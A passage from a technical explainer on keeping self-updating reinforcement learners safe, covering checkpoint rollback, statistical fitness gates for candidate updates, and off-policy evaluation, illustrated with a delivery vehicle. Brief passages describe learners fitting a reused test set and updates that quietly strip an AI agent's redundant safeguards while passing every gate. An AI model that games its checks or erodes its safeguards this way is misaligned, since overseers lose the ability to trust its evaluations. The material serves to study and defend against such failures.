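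In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, Zhang, Su and Li (2026) deliberately caused collapses by continuing to train 23 well-performing checkpoints of a PPO policy with a corrupted learning signal. PPO learns from the *advantage*, a measure of how much better an action turned out than expected. They reversed the sign of the advantage with probability p, which changed an advantage of A to (1 − 2p)A on average. At p = 0.5 the useful signal averages zero, and at p = 0.7 the learner moves in the wrong direction at 40% of normal strength. They then removed the corruption and continued training.

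They compared plain PPO with a version that cut its learning rate by 15% whenever the return dropped sharply. After mild collapses, in which the return fell by less than 30%, both recovered quickly in typical runs. Over all 23 checkpoints, the cautious version finished with the higher return 13 times and plain PPO 10 times. By chance alone, the cautious version would finish higher at least 13 times out of 23 with a probability of about one in three. It recovered more efficiently in six of the eight moderate collapses, but in only four of the 11 mild ones. After one very deep collapse, the policy did not recover before training ended.

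Zhang and colleagues didn't test rollback, so their experiment shows only that a learner can often recover without it once the cause is gone. The conditions also favoured continuing to train, because the corruption stopped on schedule and PPO has no replay buffer to preserve bad experience. The vehicle's buffer would hold data from faulty trips for another 100 trips.

Rollbacks also use up training time. Tang and colleagues compared their specialised agents with a general-purpose coding agent, giving each setup 273 training steps. The general agent rolled back four times and spent 122 of its steps repeating step numbers it had already reached. The specialised agents withdrew four changes without returning to an earlier checkpoint, so they repeated no steps. The model they trained reached 41.6% accuracy, compared with 32.1% for the general agent's model. The specialised agents also proposed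 far more changes, many of them repairs to faulty grading, so the saved steps explain only part of the gap.

Slow recovery in a laboratory only takes more computing time, but a vehicle in service delivers parcels badly until it recovers. If its return per trip has dropped from 100 to 70 and climbs back steadily over 40 trips, it loses about 600 points in total. A rollback restores most of the return at once. The operator can therefore put the old policy back in service and, if the damaged one has learned anything worth saving, let it continue learning in a simulator.

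### Keeping the newer experience

A rollback can discard the new weights but keep the new data. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, used this method to train a two-armed robot to fold clothes. Larchenko let the policy train and collect data for a while, went back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier, and trained that checkpoint on everything collected since. The simulated round of a competition involved three such rollbacks, and preparation for the real-world final involved one. The entry came first of 62 teams in the simulated round and second in the final.

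Larchenko restored earlier checkpoints to escape stagnation, not to repair a fault. A policy that trains continuously adapts to its data gradually and can settle into habits, whereas the restored policy receives a large, varied set of experience all at once. Larchenko reports that this reliably got the policy out of those habits. But this is one practitioner's account, with no matching run without rollbacks for comparison, and Larchenko calls it a case study rather than a controlled experiment.

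Combining old weights with new data worked here partly because the learner trained more often on the better recorded actions. It sampled each moment with a probability proportional to e^A, where A is the advantage, limited to between −2 and 2. The best moments were therefore sampled about 55 times (e⁴) as often as the worst. A learner that imitated every recorded action equally would have copied the newer policy's mistakes.

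The delivery vehicle could use the same approach after a week of frost, by training the dry-weather policy on the icy trips. This would be a mistake if the vehicle had learned to circle the car park, because those records show a return of 115 per trip and training on them would likely teach the restored learner to circle again. The operator would have to recompute the rewards with a corrected formula or delete those trips.

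*Anchoring* keeps the old behaviour in view while the policy adapts, which may avoid the need for a rollback. El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, keep the original replay data and critic, and train a second critic on data from the new conditions. Both critics' values lie between 0 and 1. The policy is trained to maximise

Q_new × (Q_old)^w

where Q_old is the anchor, computed on the old data, and w sets its weight. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 in the new conditions and 0.3 in the old ones, while another scores 0.7 in both. With w = 1, the products are 0.27 and 0.49, so the balanced policy wins. With w = 0.2 they are 0.71 and 0.65, and the specialist wins.

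The researchers tested this on a small racing drone that had learned to fly in simulation. They tethered it and had it practise mostly gentle manoeuvres. When it adapted without an anchor, it forgot how to follow sharp commands and sometimes lost control suddenly. With an anchor, its errors stayed within a controllable range. In free flight, 15 rounds of anchored adaptation cut the average current from 13.7 to 7.2 amperes. The average tracking error rose from 12.6 to 14.1 but varied much less.

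An anchor can also produce a poor compromise. In one demonstration, a simulated pendulum learned to lean left and then trained to lean right. With the anchor, it stood upright, which met neither goal. The vehicle could have this problem on ice, because none of its sensors detects ice. At the same speed and distance to a corner, the old data would call for gentle braking and the new data for early braking, so the policy might settle on something too timid for dry paths and too fast for icy ones. A temperature reading would help the policy distinguish icy paths from dry ones. El Mabsout and colleagues add that the saved data become less suitable as the policy differs more from the one that collected them.

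### How far back, how long to wait, and when to stop

An operator can combine these findings into a rule. Nobody has tested the version below, and its numbers are for the example vehicle only.

CUSUM estimates when the decline began. In the earlier example, the alarm came on the ninth trip after S was last zero, so the fault probably began about nine trips before the alarm. The operator should pick a tested checkpoint from before that point, with some margin because the estimate is rough and the learner may have become unstable before its return fell.

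Restoring an older checkpoint discards more learning. If the vehicle improves by 0.1 points per trip, a checkpoint from 40 trips before the fault is 4 points worse than the policy at its best. While relearning at the same speed, the vehicle loses a total of 4 × 40/2 = 80 points, compared with 5 points for a checkpoint from 10 trips before the fault. Another 30-point collapse would lose about 90 points before CUSUM detected it, so the older checkpoint is worth the extra 75-point loss only if it lowers the chance of another collapse by more than 83 percentage points. The operator can seldom be that sure at first, so it makes sense to start with the more recent checkpoint and a lower learning rate.

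Each time the fault returns, the operator should go back twice as far as before. In the K2-Horizon run, going back 20 steps failed more than forty times and going back 520 worked. Doubling from 20 would have passed 520 on the sixth attempt. If a collapse could injure someone or damage the vehicle, the operator should start further back, or not resume learning on the street at all.

After a rollback, the software must clear the trigger's memory. Otherwise, three trips at 70 under the faulty policy and two at 100 under the restored one would average 82, and the five-trip trigger would fire again. The restored policy should then drive ten trips without learning. If its true mean is still 100, the ten-trip average will fall below 90 less than one time in a thousand. If its true mean is now only 85, the average will fall below 90 about 94% of the time. An average below 90 therefore suggests that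 the conditions or the vehicle have changed, so another rollback is unlikely to help.

If the ten trips go well, learning can resume, but the danger remains until the learner passes the point where it failed before. If the last collapse came 30 trips after the checkpoint, 30 good trips are weak evidence that the problem is gone, and the operator might wait for 60 before treating the next alarm as a new problem. Meanwhile, the braking routine still handles emergencies, and CUSUM alarms still apply.

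After a third alarm within 200 trips, the operator should freeze the best-tested policy and call an engineer. False alarms occur every 931 trips on average, so three would occur by chance in only about one in 700 periods of 200 trips. Continuing would also lose more points than it gains, because a learner that improves by 0.1 points per trip for 30 trips gains about 45 points in total and then loses 90 in the collapse. A warning sign can justify stopping earlier. For language models that collapse late in training, Verma recommends reducing the learning rate gradually and stopping when entropy reaches a set floor.

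### Compatible versions and physical damage

An intact checkpoint may still not fit the system around it. For example, a software update might change the speed reading from metres per second to kilometres per hour. At 2 metres per second, a policy saved before the update would then receive the number 7.2 and brake as if the speed were 7.2 metres per second. Luo and colleagues recommend recording each saved component's inputs, the meaning of its outputs, the software it relies on and the physical conditions in which it last worked. The safety monitor needs such a record too, because it may have been validated for a particular policy or braking strength.

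Restoring everything to the same date can also be a mistake. If an engineer corrected the reward formula after the checkpoint, a full rollback would bring the error back. Before a restart, the supervising agent in Tang and colleagues' system decides which recent changes to keep.

If ten vehicles in a fleet share one learner, restoring only the learner leaves the faulty policy running on all ten, and they keep sending back data from that policy. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that recovery has to coordinate the saved state with the parts of the system that are still running. Each vehicle should label its trips with the policy version and change policies between trips, since changing controllers mid-corner can itself cause instability. El Mabsout and colleagues' drone checked every new network for transmission errors and then replaced the old one in a single step,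 so it never flew with a mix of the two.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint does not repair physical damage. Suppose the vehicle hits a kerb under the faulty policy and bends a wheel. The restored policy then averages 88 instead of 100, CUSUM raises another alarm, and an automatic rule restores an even older checkpoint, although the wheel is still bent. Someone should therefore inspect the vehicle after a collapse before comparing any policies. Luo and colleagues also say that limits on trials and a way to stop them should be in place before the system adopts an update.

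## Fitness gates that test an update before it is adopted

Unlike a rollback, a fitness gate can stop a faulty update before the vehicle makes any bad deliveries with it. The candidate in the first section was easy to detect because it was 30 points worse than the incumbent. Most updates change the return far less, and a gate that can't measure small changes will accept some harmful updates and reject some useful ones.

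### Keeping whichever policy scores higher

The simplest gate, often called *greedy*, adopts the candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent. With 20 trips per policy, as in the first section, a candidate that is truly 5 points worse passes about 6% of the time, one that is 2 points worse passes 26% of the time, and a copy of the incumbent passes half the time.

These odds are acceptable for a single update, but the errors add up when the gate runs after every update. Suppose the learning rate is too high, so that four in five updates lower the vehicle's mean return by 2 points and the rest raise it by 2. Out of 100 updates, the gate adopts about 21 of the 80 harmful ones and 15 of the 20 useful ones. The mean return falls from 100 to about 87, even though each of the 36 adopted updates outscored the policy it replaced in the gate's test. The gate slows the decline but doesn't prevent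 it, and adopting every update would have lowered the return much further.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this effect in small language models that edited their own instructions to improve. A greedy gate scored each edit on the same 40 questions. In runs where no large improvement was available, the gate adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these edits did not help on 120 other questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

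Programs that learn the board game Go by playing against themselves have used very different gates. KataGo, the program in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), promoted a candidate if it won at least 100 of 200 games against the incumbent. A candidate that would win 45% of its games in the long run passes this test about 9% of the time. In *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), a candidate had to win 55% of 400 games. The 45% candidate passes that test less than 3% of the time, but a candidate that would win 55% of its games in the long run fails it about half the time. *SAI* (2019) promoted every new network without a test.

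A greedy gate can also become too strict if it compares each candidate with a stored score. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a robot policy that became the incumbent after succeeding in 63% of 100 episodes. Over 1,200 episodes its success rate was 56.5%, so the bar for every later candidate was 6.5 percentage points too high. Retesting the incumbent alongside each candidate removes this bias but doubles the number of test runs.

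### Reward profiling

Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, added greedy gates to three reinforcement learning algorithms. After each update, the software runs a few episodes with each available policy and keeps the one with the highest average return. The method has three variants:

- *Lookback* chooses between the old policy and the new one.
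- *Mix-up* chooses between the old policy and a blend, whose weights are λ × new + (1 − λ) × old.
- *Three-Points* chooses among the old policy, the new one and the blend.

Noise can hide real improvements, so Lookback may reject one update after another and stall learning. The blend is meant to prevent this with a smaller step from the old policy, which should be less risky than the full update. However, averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour, and a network halfway between two good ones can still drive badly.

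Ahmed and colleagues also calculate how many episodes a reliable comparison needs. If returns lie between 0 and B, and every estimate over T updates must be within ε of the truth with a failure probability of at most δ, each policy needs

E ≥ B² / (2ε²) × ln(2T/δ)

episodes per comparison. For returns scaled to between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05, 100 updates and a 5% failure probability, this is 200 × ln 4,000, or about 1,659 episodes. The experiments used 5 to 10. Ahmed and colleagues reply that the bound assumes the worst case and that real returns varied much less. That is reasonable, but with 5 episodes the formula allows an error of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee offers no support for the experiments.

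Even with 1,659 episodes, an accepted update may lower the return by 2ε, or 0.1, if the old policy's estimate is 0.05 too low and the new policy's is 0.05 too high. The bound does not rule out several such losses in a row.

The experiments covered eight simulated control tasks, with five runs of 100,000 steps for each combination of task, algorithm and gate. One of the algorithms was TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that sets a hard limit on how far each update can move the policy. The table gives some of the final average returns, with standard deviations.

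| Task and algorithm | No gate | Lookback | Mix-up | Three-Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, TRPO | −73 ± 24 | −15 ± 11 | 31 ± 45 | 42 ± 46 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 576 ± 750 | 909 ± 331 | 1,138 ± 186 | 931 ± 345 |
| Humanoid, DDPG | −120 ± 27 | 43 ± 13 | 52 ± 14 | 57 ± 14 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 97 ± 378 | 34 ± 597 | −1,004 ± 410 | 96 ± 562 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 1,196 ± 465 | 857 ± 526 | 647 ± 284 | 724 ± 219 |
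| BipedalWalker, TRPO | 105 ± 57 | −35 ± 11 | −18 ± 7 | −28 ± 16 |

Three-Points raised the average return on all eight tasks with DDPG, but on only three of the eight with each of PPO and TRPO. DDPG is the least stable of the three algorithms and has no built-in limit on the size of an update, so a gate has more to correct. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs.

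On BipedalWalker, TRPO learned to walk fairly well without a gate, and every variant of the gate lowered its return by more than 120 points. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lack of gains to conservatism. Each run had only about ten rounds of updates, so one wrong rejection wasted roughly a tenth of the training. The gates reduced the variability of the returns by 56% to 82%, but only because the policies were consistently poor.

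A separate experiment varied the number of test episodes per policy for DDPG on Hopper. Learning was still erratic with 10 or 20 episodes, fast and fairly steady with 50 to 100, and steadier but slow with 200. The main experiments used 5 episodes, fewer than the 50 to 100 that worked best here.

### Paired tests

A gate needs fewer trials if both policies face the same conditions, as does the comparison after an alarm. In a *paired* test, the vehicle drives each route once with each policy, and the gate uses only the difference between the two results.

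In Ma and Wu's example from the section on known-good policies, 117 pairs per comparison do the work of 4,229. A pair scores +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the stored policy does, and 0 if the results match. The gate must show that the candidate's average score is at least −0.05 on each old task. To keep the total chance of an error over all updates below δ = 5%, attempt number t may use an error allowance of

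α = 6δ / (π²t²)

which is 3.04% for the first attempt. With m = 3 comparisons, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible scores, needs

n ≥ 2 ln(2m/α) / 0.05² = 4,229

pairs per comparison. It needs this many even if every pair is a tie, because it allows for scores that swing between −1 and +1.

The *paired binomial* test counts the disagreements instead. If the candidate truly lost 5% of pairs, the chance of seeing no loss in n pairs would be 0.95ⁿ. The test gives each of its bounds an error allowance of α/(4m), or 0.25%, so it needs

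n ≥ ln(α/4m) / ln 0.95 = 117

pairs. Counting both policies and all three comparisons, that is 702 trials instead of 25,374.

Pairing trials reduces the number needed by less if the two policies often disagree. If each policy succeeds where the other fails on 10% of trials, they are equally good overall, but the paired binomial test needs roughly 1,100 pairs per comparison to show it. Policies that rarely disagree are probably uncommon with neural networks, because a single update can change behaviour in many situations at once.

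Ma and Wu's gate accepts the candidate if every lower bound clears its limit and rejects it if any upper bound is below its limit. Otherwise it defers the decision and keeps the incumbent in place until there is money for more trials.

### Betting on the candidate

Running a fixed number of trials is wasteful when the result is clear early. But an operator who keeps checking an ordinary test and stops as soon as it looks significant will make too many false promotions. In Yu's simulations, checking a paired test after every 100 episodes raised the rate from the intended 5% to 16%.

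PACE avoids this problem by testing the candidate with a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the candidate in each pair of trials. Its money grows by a factor of 1.5 if the candidate wins, halves if the candidate loses, and stays the same if they tie. The gate adopts the candidate when the money reaches 20 units.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bet is at best fair, so the expected amount of money never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20, no matter how often the operator checks. Each win multiplies the money by 1.5, so eight straight wins are enough (1.5⁸ is about 25.6), but seven are not (1.5⁷ is about 17.1). With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

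The size of the bet determines which improvements the gate can detect. If each bet is half the money, the total grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the decisive pairs. A candidate that wins 80% of them is adopted after about 16 decisive pairs, but one that wins 60% will usually be rejected, even though it is better. Betting a fifth of the money lowers the break-even point to 55%, but strong candidates then take longer to pass.

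ZayxShawn tested PACE by planting one harmful instruction that the model could remove. In all five runs per model, PACE made only that change, while the greedy gate made three or more changes per run, 30% to 42% of which did not help. With the smaller of the two models, both gates reached the same accuracy. With the larger one, the average gain was 74 percentage points with PACE and 54 with the greedy gate, but the greedy runs varied so much that the difference may be chance. When the planted instruction did less damage, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy gate 18. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE in the main comparison, so most of the benefit came from using a statistical test at all.

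All of these experiments edited prompts rather than updating a controller's weights. Trials on a controller take longer, and their results are seldom simply right or wrong.

If the policy with the higher return won each pair, PACE could adopt a dangerous candidate. Suppose a candidate gains 2 points on nine trips out of ten and loses 40 on the tenth. It wins 90% of the pairs, so PACE would almost certainly adopt it, although it lowers the average return by 2.2 points.

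Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the bet to any score with known limits. With scores scaled to between 0 and 1, each pair multiplies the money by

1 + ξ (r_candidate − r_incumbent)

where the stake ξ is between 0 and 1 and the software adjusts it from earlier results. If the vehicle's returns range from 0 to 150, a full stake on the candidate that sometimes loses 40 points would shrink the money over time, so the gate would probably reject it.

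On five tasks with real robots, the best test that scored only success or failure needed 376 trials in total. The new test, which used scores with partial credit, needed 286. An older betting test needed 260 with the same scores, so partial credit mattered more than the new test. In simulation, conclusive comparisons of reinforcement learning policies took 8 to 267 trials per policy.

Accepting any distribution of scores requires more data. For the vehicle, a 10-point improvement would need about 50 pairs to pass, whereas the conventional test described earlier needs 13 trips per policy. More data is needed because typical differences are small compared with the range of 150.

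### Repeated testing on one validation set

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so if a learner proposes 100 useless updates, the gate may adopt five on average. Ma and Wu's shrinking allowance covers the whole run, but it leaves only 0.76% for the second attempt and 0.03% for the tenth, so later updates need increasingly strong evidence. ZayxShawn tried a correction across the whole run and found that it sometimes rejected the one real improvement.

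*TAME* (2026) compares several other rules for self-improving systems. One, SGM, also spreads its error budget over the run. Another, TRUST, adopts any update that is at most slightly worse than the current version, so small losses can accumulate.

None of these allowances fully covers a second problem, which arises when every test uses the same trips. If the gate always uses the same 20 routes, an update is more likely to pass if it happens to suit them, and the next update builds on it. After many rounds, the policy may score well on those routes without having improved anywhere else. *ReForge* (2026), which uses a language model to revise controllers for video streaming, has a similar limitation. Its gate tests each revision on the same 16 recorded episodes that prompted it, so a pass can't show that the revision works for the network as a whole. Showing that requires testing on separate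 episodes after each stage.

The best way to keep the learner from fitting the test is to draw new routes each time. Where that is impossible, the gate can reveal less about the results. TAME describes a system called REUSE that keeps one set of tests but reports to the proposer only whether the candidate passed, which gives the learner much less information to fit.

Pairing can also give misleading results if the two policies run under different conditions. In Yu's simulations, the betting test stayed within its stated error rate when both policies shared the same conditions. When each policy had its own conditions, tests that treated every trial as independent wrongly promoted candidates in 12% to 51% of runs. The vehicle's operator should therefore run both policies on each route and choose at random which goes first.

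### Where gates protected the learner and where they held it back

In *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a gate helps when the training method is harmful. Their policy controlled a simulated robot arm on two sets of ten tasks and learned from its own attempts. One training method imitated the successful attempts, which gradually made the policy worse. After each round of training, the gate ran the old and new policies from the same 200 newly drawn starting positions and kept the new policy if it did at least as well.

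After six rounds, the gated policies' success rates were 8.4 to 15.5 percentage points higher than the ungated ones', depending on the tasks and the test. The gated run did better in all 12 comparisons between individual runs. On one set of tasks, success fell from 59.3% to 45.5% without the gate and from 60.2% to 58.0% with it. The gate therefore preserved most of the policy's skill but added none, since it can only choose among the policies that training produces. In one ungated run, success fell to 1.2%, while the matching gated run ended at 55.1%.

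This gate was greedy, and its measurements were noisy. The measured difference between a policy and its successor had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so an update that lost 2 points would pass more than a quarter of the time. The gate still worked well, probably because the bad updates it had to stop often lost much more than 2 points.

The gate's strictness made little difference with a sound training method, which compared several attempts at the same task and reinforced the better ones. Wang and colleagues tested this method with the strict gate and with a relaxed one that tolerated drops of up to 5 points. After twelve rounds, the relaxed gate was ahead by 0.3 to 1.7 points, which could be chance. They didn't test the method without a gate, so their results don't show whether it needed one.

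In one run, success in practice fell from 58% to 3% over several rounds, while the policy that the gate had kept still scored 64.5% in validation. The robot's actions included random variation during practice but not during the gate's tests, which may be why the gate did not detect the drop. After that, the learner had almost no successes to learn from, and the gate rejected nearly all its updates.

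Luo and colleagues cite a similar benefit for an AI agent that revised a robot's control software. Adopting every revision made the robot perform worse within a few rounds, but keeping only revisions that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%, with 100 test runs per round.

Ma and Wu found the opposite when the training method was good. Their simulated robot learned eight new pushing tasks one after another, and each update could use up to 2,000 test episodes. The table gives averages over 32 runs.

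| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Adopt updates trained only on the new task | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Adopt updates that also replay old tasks | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gate with Hoeffding's inequality | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Gate with the paired binomial test | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

A *missed opportunity* is a round in which at least one candidate met every requirement but the system adopted no such candidate. Ma and Wu count rounds because counting candidates would give a gate that adopts one of four good candidates a 75% miss rate, even though it missed no opportunity in that round.

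The gate with Hoeffding's inequality adopted no updates, so it adopted no harmful ones. The paired gate also adopted nothing harmful, but it stopped adopting updates after about three. It stopped because, under Ma and Wu's formulas, every task the robot learns adds another comparison and every new attempt has a smaller error allowance. After three adoptions, the fourth attempt needed at least 185 pairs for each of six comparisons, but the budget allowed only 166, so no further update could pass, however good it was. When Ma and Wu gave different gates the same sequence of candidates, raising the budget from 2,000 to 20,000 episodes increased the paired gate's adoptions from 81 to 229 out of 256.

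Replaying old tasks during training left no forgetting for the gate to prevent. Ma and Wu designed the simulation to be easy, with one action per attempt and a separate adjustment for each task, so replay may work less well on a real robot. But the result shows that a gate's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits when the updates are already safe.

Yu reports another case where testing did not help. Eight checkpoints came from a single training run that happened to keep improving. The last one had a 60.0% success rate on five held-out tasks. Every method that chose a checkpoint from measurements on five other tasks scored between 50.0% and 54.4%, and the strictest gate did worst. Different checkpoints did best on the two sets of tasks, so more trials barely helped. Yu expects the opposite result from a run that gets worse towards the end.

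### When a gate pays

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a condition for a gated learner to improve on average. Let h be the share of updates that are harmful. A useful update gains G points per trip and a harmful one loses L. The gate passes a share a of the useful updates, which is its *power*, and a share b of the harmful ones. The average effect of an update is positive when

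(1 − h) a G > h b L

However, the learner might improve even faster without the gate. To find out whether the gate is worth having, the operator needs to compare the harm it prevents with the gains it blocks and the cost of the trials. Let D be the number of trips for which a harmful update would have stayed in use, T the number of trips until the learner finds a rejected improvement again, and C the cost of one test in points of return. The gate pays when

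h (1 − b) L D > (1 − h)(1 − a) G T + C

Suppose the vehicle uses a greedy gate with 20 trips per policy. Useful updates gain 1 point, so 62% of them pass. When the gate rejects an improvement, the learner takes 30 trips to find it again. The table gives the result per update, in points of return.

| Harmful updates | Time in use without a gate | Harm avoided | Gains missed | Most that each of the 40 test trips may cost |
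|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10, losing 30 points | 100 trips, with no monitor | 300 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 1 in 10, losing 30 points | 3 trips, with CUSUM and a rollback | 9 | 10 | The gate does not pay |
| 1 in 2, losing 5 points | 38 trips, with CUSUM and a rollback | 90 | 6 | 2.1 |

CUSUM catches large declines so fast that a gate adds little protection against them. The gate is more useful against small declines, which CUSUM takes weeks of deliveries to detect if the vehicle makes only a few trips a day. The calculation leaves out physical damage. If a harmful update could injure someone, that possible loss outweighs everything in the formula, and the test has to happen before the candidate controls the vehicle on the street.

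The number of points a test trip loses depends on where it happens. A trip in a simulator loses almost none. A trip on a closed course takes the place of a whole delivery, worth about 100 points, and none of the cases in the table would justify that loss. Test trips can also be real deliveries, but this exposes customers to the candidate. Twenty deliveries with a policy that is 30 points worse lose 600 points, while adopting the policy and waiting for CUSUM to detect the decline loses about 90. A gate that tests on real deliveries should therefore be able to stop early. An operator can sometimes avoid test trips by judging the candidate from recorded trips.

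The formula also explains why the experiments gave different results. Most updates from Wang and colleagues' imitation method were harmful, so h was high and the gate could prevent a lot of harm. Ma and Wu's replay method caused no forgetting, so h was close to zero and the gate could only block useful updates. An operator who doesn't know h can start with a strict gate and relax it if harmful updates turn out to be rare.

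The operator can measure b by sending known bad policies through the gate. According to *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), it takes about 59 separate bad cases, all rejected, to show that a checker wrongly passes at most 5% of bad cases. Repeated runs of the same case don't count as separate ones. In one of the paper's experiments, all four of the checker's wrong passes were on a single task. For the vehicle, the bad cases could be faulty policies that earlier rollbacks removed, provided their faults differ.

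### Harm that a higher average can hide

A candidate update can pass a test of average performance and still get much worse at an important task. If it gains 4 points on each of nine routes and loses 20 on the tenth, the average rises by 1.6 points. Luo and colleagues recommend checking each task separately as well as the total. But every extra check needs its own trials, and as Ma and Wu's gate shows, a list of protected tasks can quickly use up the available trials.

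Some losses don't appear on any task. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies AI agents whose instructions contain overlapping safeguards. Removing one of them changes no measured result as long as another still does the same work, so a gate has no reason to object. With a greedy gate, a candidate that behaves identically to the incumbent passes with probability

(1 − π) / 2

where π is here the chance that the two get the same total score. The loss becomes visible only when conditions change and the remaining safeguard fails. The vehicle might slow down near schools both because it sees children and because the path is narrow there. An update that removed the first habit would pass every test until the council widened the path.

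Requiring a clear gain makes such losses less likely, because an update that changes nothing measurable will rarely pass. But an update that removes a safeguard and also improves something else can still pass. To detect that loss, the operator would have to disable the other safeguard during the test.

### Filtering the data instead of the update

Some systems filter the experience before the learner trains on it. This differs from a fitness gate, which tests the updated policy before the controller adopts it.

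*EWAM* (Zhou and Miao, 2026) filters the experience of a simulated robot arm that puts a banana in a bowl. An attempt can enter the robot's memory or contribute to an update only if it meets minimum scores for safety and task completion and stays within limits on gripping force, smoothness of movement, path length (1.2 metres) and time (15 seconds). The complete system took 9.3 seconds on average, compared with 25.6 for the original policy, and both always succeeded. No experiment removed only the filter, so its contribution is unknown.

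The original policy's average attempt took 25.6 seconds and covered 1.81 metres, so it would have failed two of the six conditions. Such a strict filter admits little experience at first. Zhou and Miao say the thresholds are specific to their tasks.

A policy can get worse even when it is trained on good data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the harmful training method used only successful attempts, but the policy still got worse without a gate. Too high a learning rate can also degrade a policy, even with clean data.

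Bad trips can also contain information that the learner needs. The dry-weather policy averages 60 on ice, so if the vehicle's filter accepted only trips that returned at least 85, it would keep about one in 160 of that policy's icy trips. The learner would then have almost no chance to learn to drive on ice. A gate lets it train on all the icy trips and then tests whether the resulting policy drives better.

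## Staying with the baseline where data are thin

A fitness gate needs repeated trials of the candidate, and these take a long time on a real robot, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues note in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026). But the delivery vehicle already has records of thousands of trips with its existing policy, the *baseline*, and an operator can sometimes use them to judge a candidate before it drives the vehicle. Where the records hold too little evidence, the learner can keep the baseline's behaviour.

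### Estimating a return from old trips

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well one policy would perform from data that another policy collected. The basic method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to trips that the candidate would have been more likely to make than the baseline was. Suppose the baseline starts each trip by choosing between the park and the street with equal probability. Park trips return 110 on average and street trips 90. If a candidate would choose the park 80% of the time, each park trip gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each street trip 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimate is (1.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90)/2 = 106, which is the candidate's true average return, calculated without running the candidate.

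For a trip with many decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios:

w = Π π_candidate(a | s) / π_baseline(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and the software must have recorded this probability. The weighted return, w times the trip's return, has the right average if the baseline has some chance of taking each action that the candidate might take.

However, a product of many ratios can be enormous. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies to about 13,800, while a ratio of 0.9 at each step gives 0.00003. Suppose the baseline brakes gently or firmly with equal probability at each of the vehicle's 600 decisions, and the candidate brakes gently 55% of the time. A typical trip then has a weight of about 0.05, and a few trips with much larger weights bring the average up to 1. The average squared weight is 1.01⁶⁰⁰, or about 390. Even with a common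 correction that divides by the total weight, 3,900 recorded trips provide only about as much information as ten trips driven by the candidate.

Tasks with one decision per episode, such as choosing an advertisement, have only one ratio. For longer tasks, *CoinDICE* (2020) replaces the product of ratios with a correction for how often each policy reaches each situation, but it must estimate that correction from the same data.

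### High Confidence Policy Improvement

An estimate alone doesn't justify replacing the baseline. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, add a confidence bound and the option of changing nothing:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded trips in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate that seems likely to pass the test.
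3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
4. If the bound is at least the required return, normally the baseline's, adopt the candidate. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

The method tests only one candidate because trying two on the same data could double the chance of approving a bad one.

The strictest of their three bounds first scales returns to between 0 and 1, then caps each weighted return at a limit c so that a single trip can't dominate. If the n capped values have mean m and variance s², the bound is

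m − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n)

where δ is the accepted chance of error.

Suppose a candidate has a true return of 110 and differs from the baseline at only 80 of the 600 decisions, with the same 55% preference for gentle braking. If returns range from 0 to 150, rescaling them to between 0 and 1 turns the baseline's 100 into 0.667 and the candidate's 110 into 0.733. With c = 5, the capped values have a mean of about 0.72 and a standard deviation of about 0.74. For 400 test trips and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.72 − 0.108 − 0.101 = 0.51, or 77 points. This is below the baseline's 100, so the result is "No Solution Found". The candidate would need about 2,800 test trips to pass, or 3,500 trips including the training set. The conventional test described earlier needs only 13 trips with each policy to detect the same 10-point gap, but it requires driving with the candidate on the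 road.

The other two bounds, a t-test and a bootstrap (which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data), need less data but rely on approximations that can let the error rate exceed δ. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, no change passed the strict bound with 50 recorded episodes, but some did with 900. When the candidate could move only a limited distance from the baseline, 400 episodes were enough. When the best approved policy was repeatedly used to collect new data, improvements passed the bootstrap test with as few as 50 episodes. The rate of wrong approvals stayed below 0.6%, well under the 5% allowed.

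As with PACE, the 5% applies to each round separately. The original paper gave the chance of at least one bad approval over k rounds as at most 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

Newer bounds use data more efficiently. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds from bets like those in PACE, but it addresses tasks with a single decision.

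### SPIBB: copying the baseline

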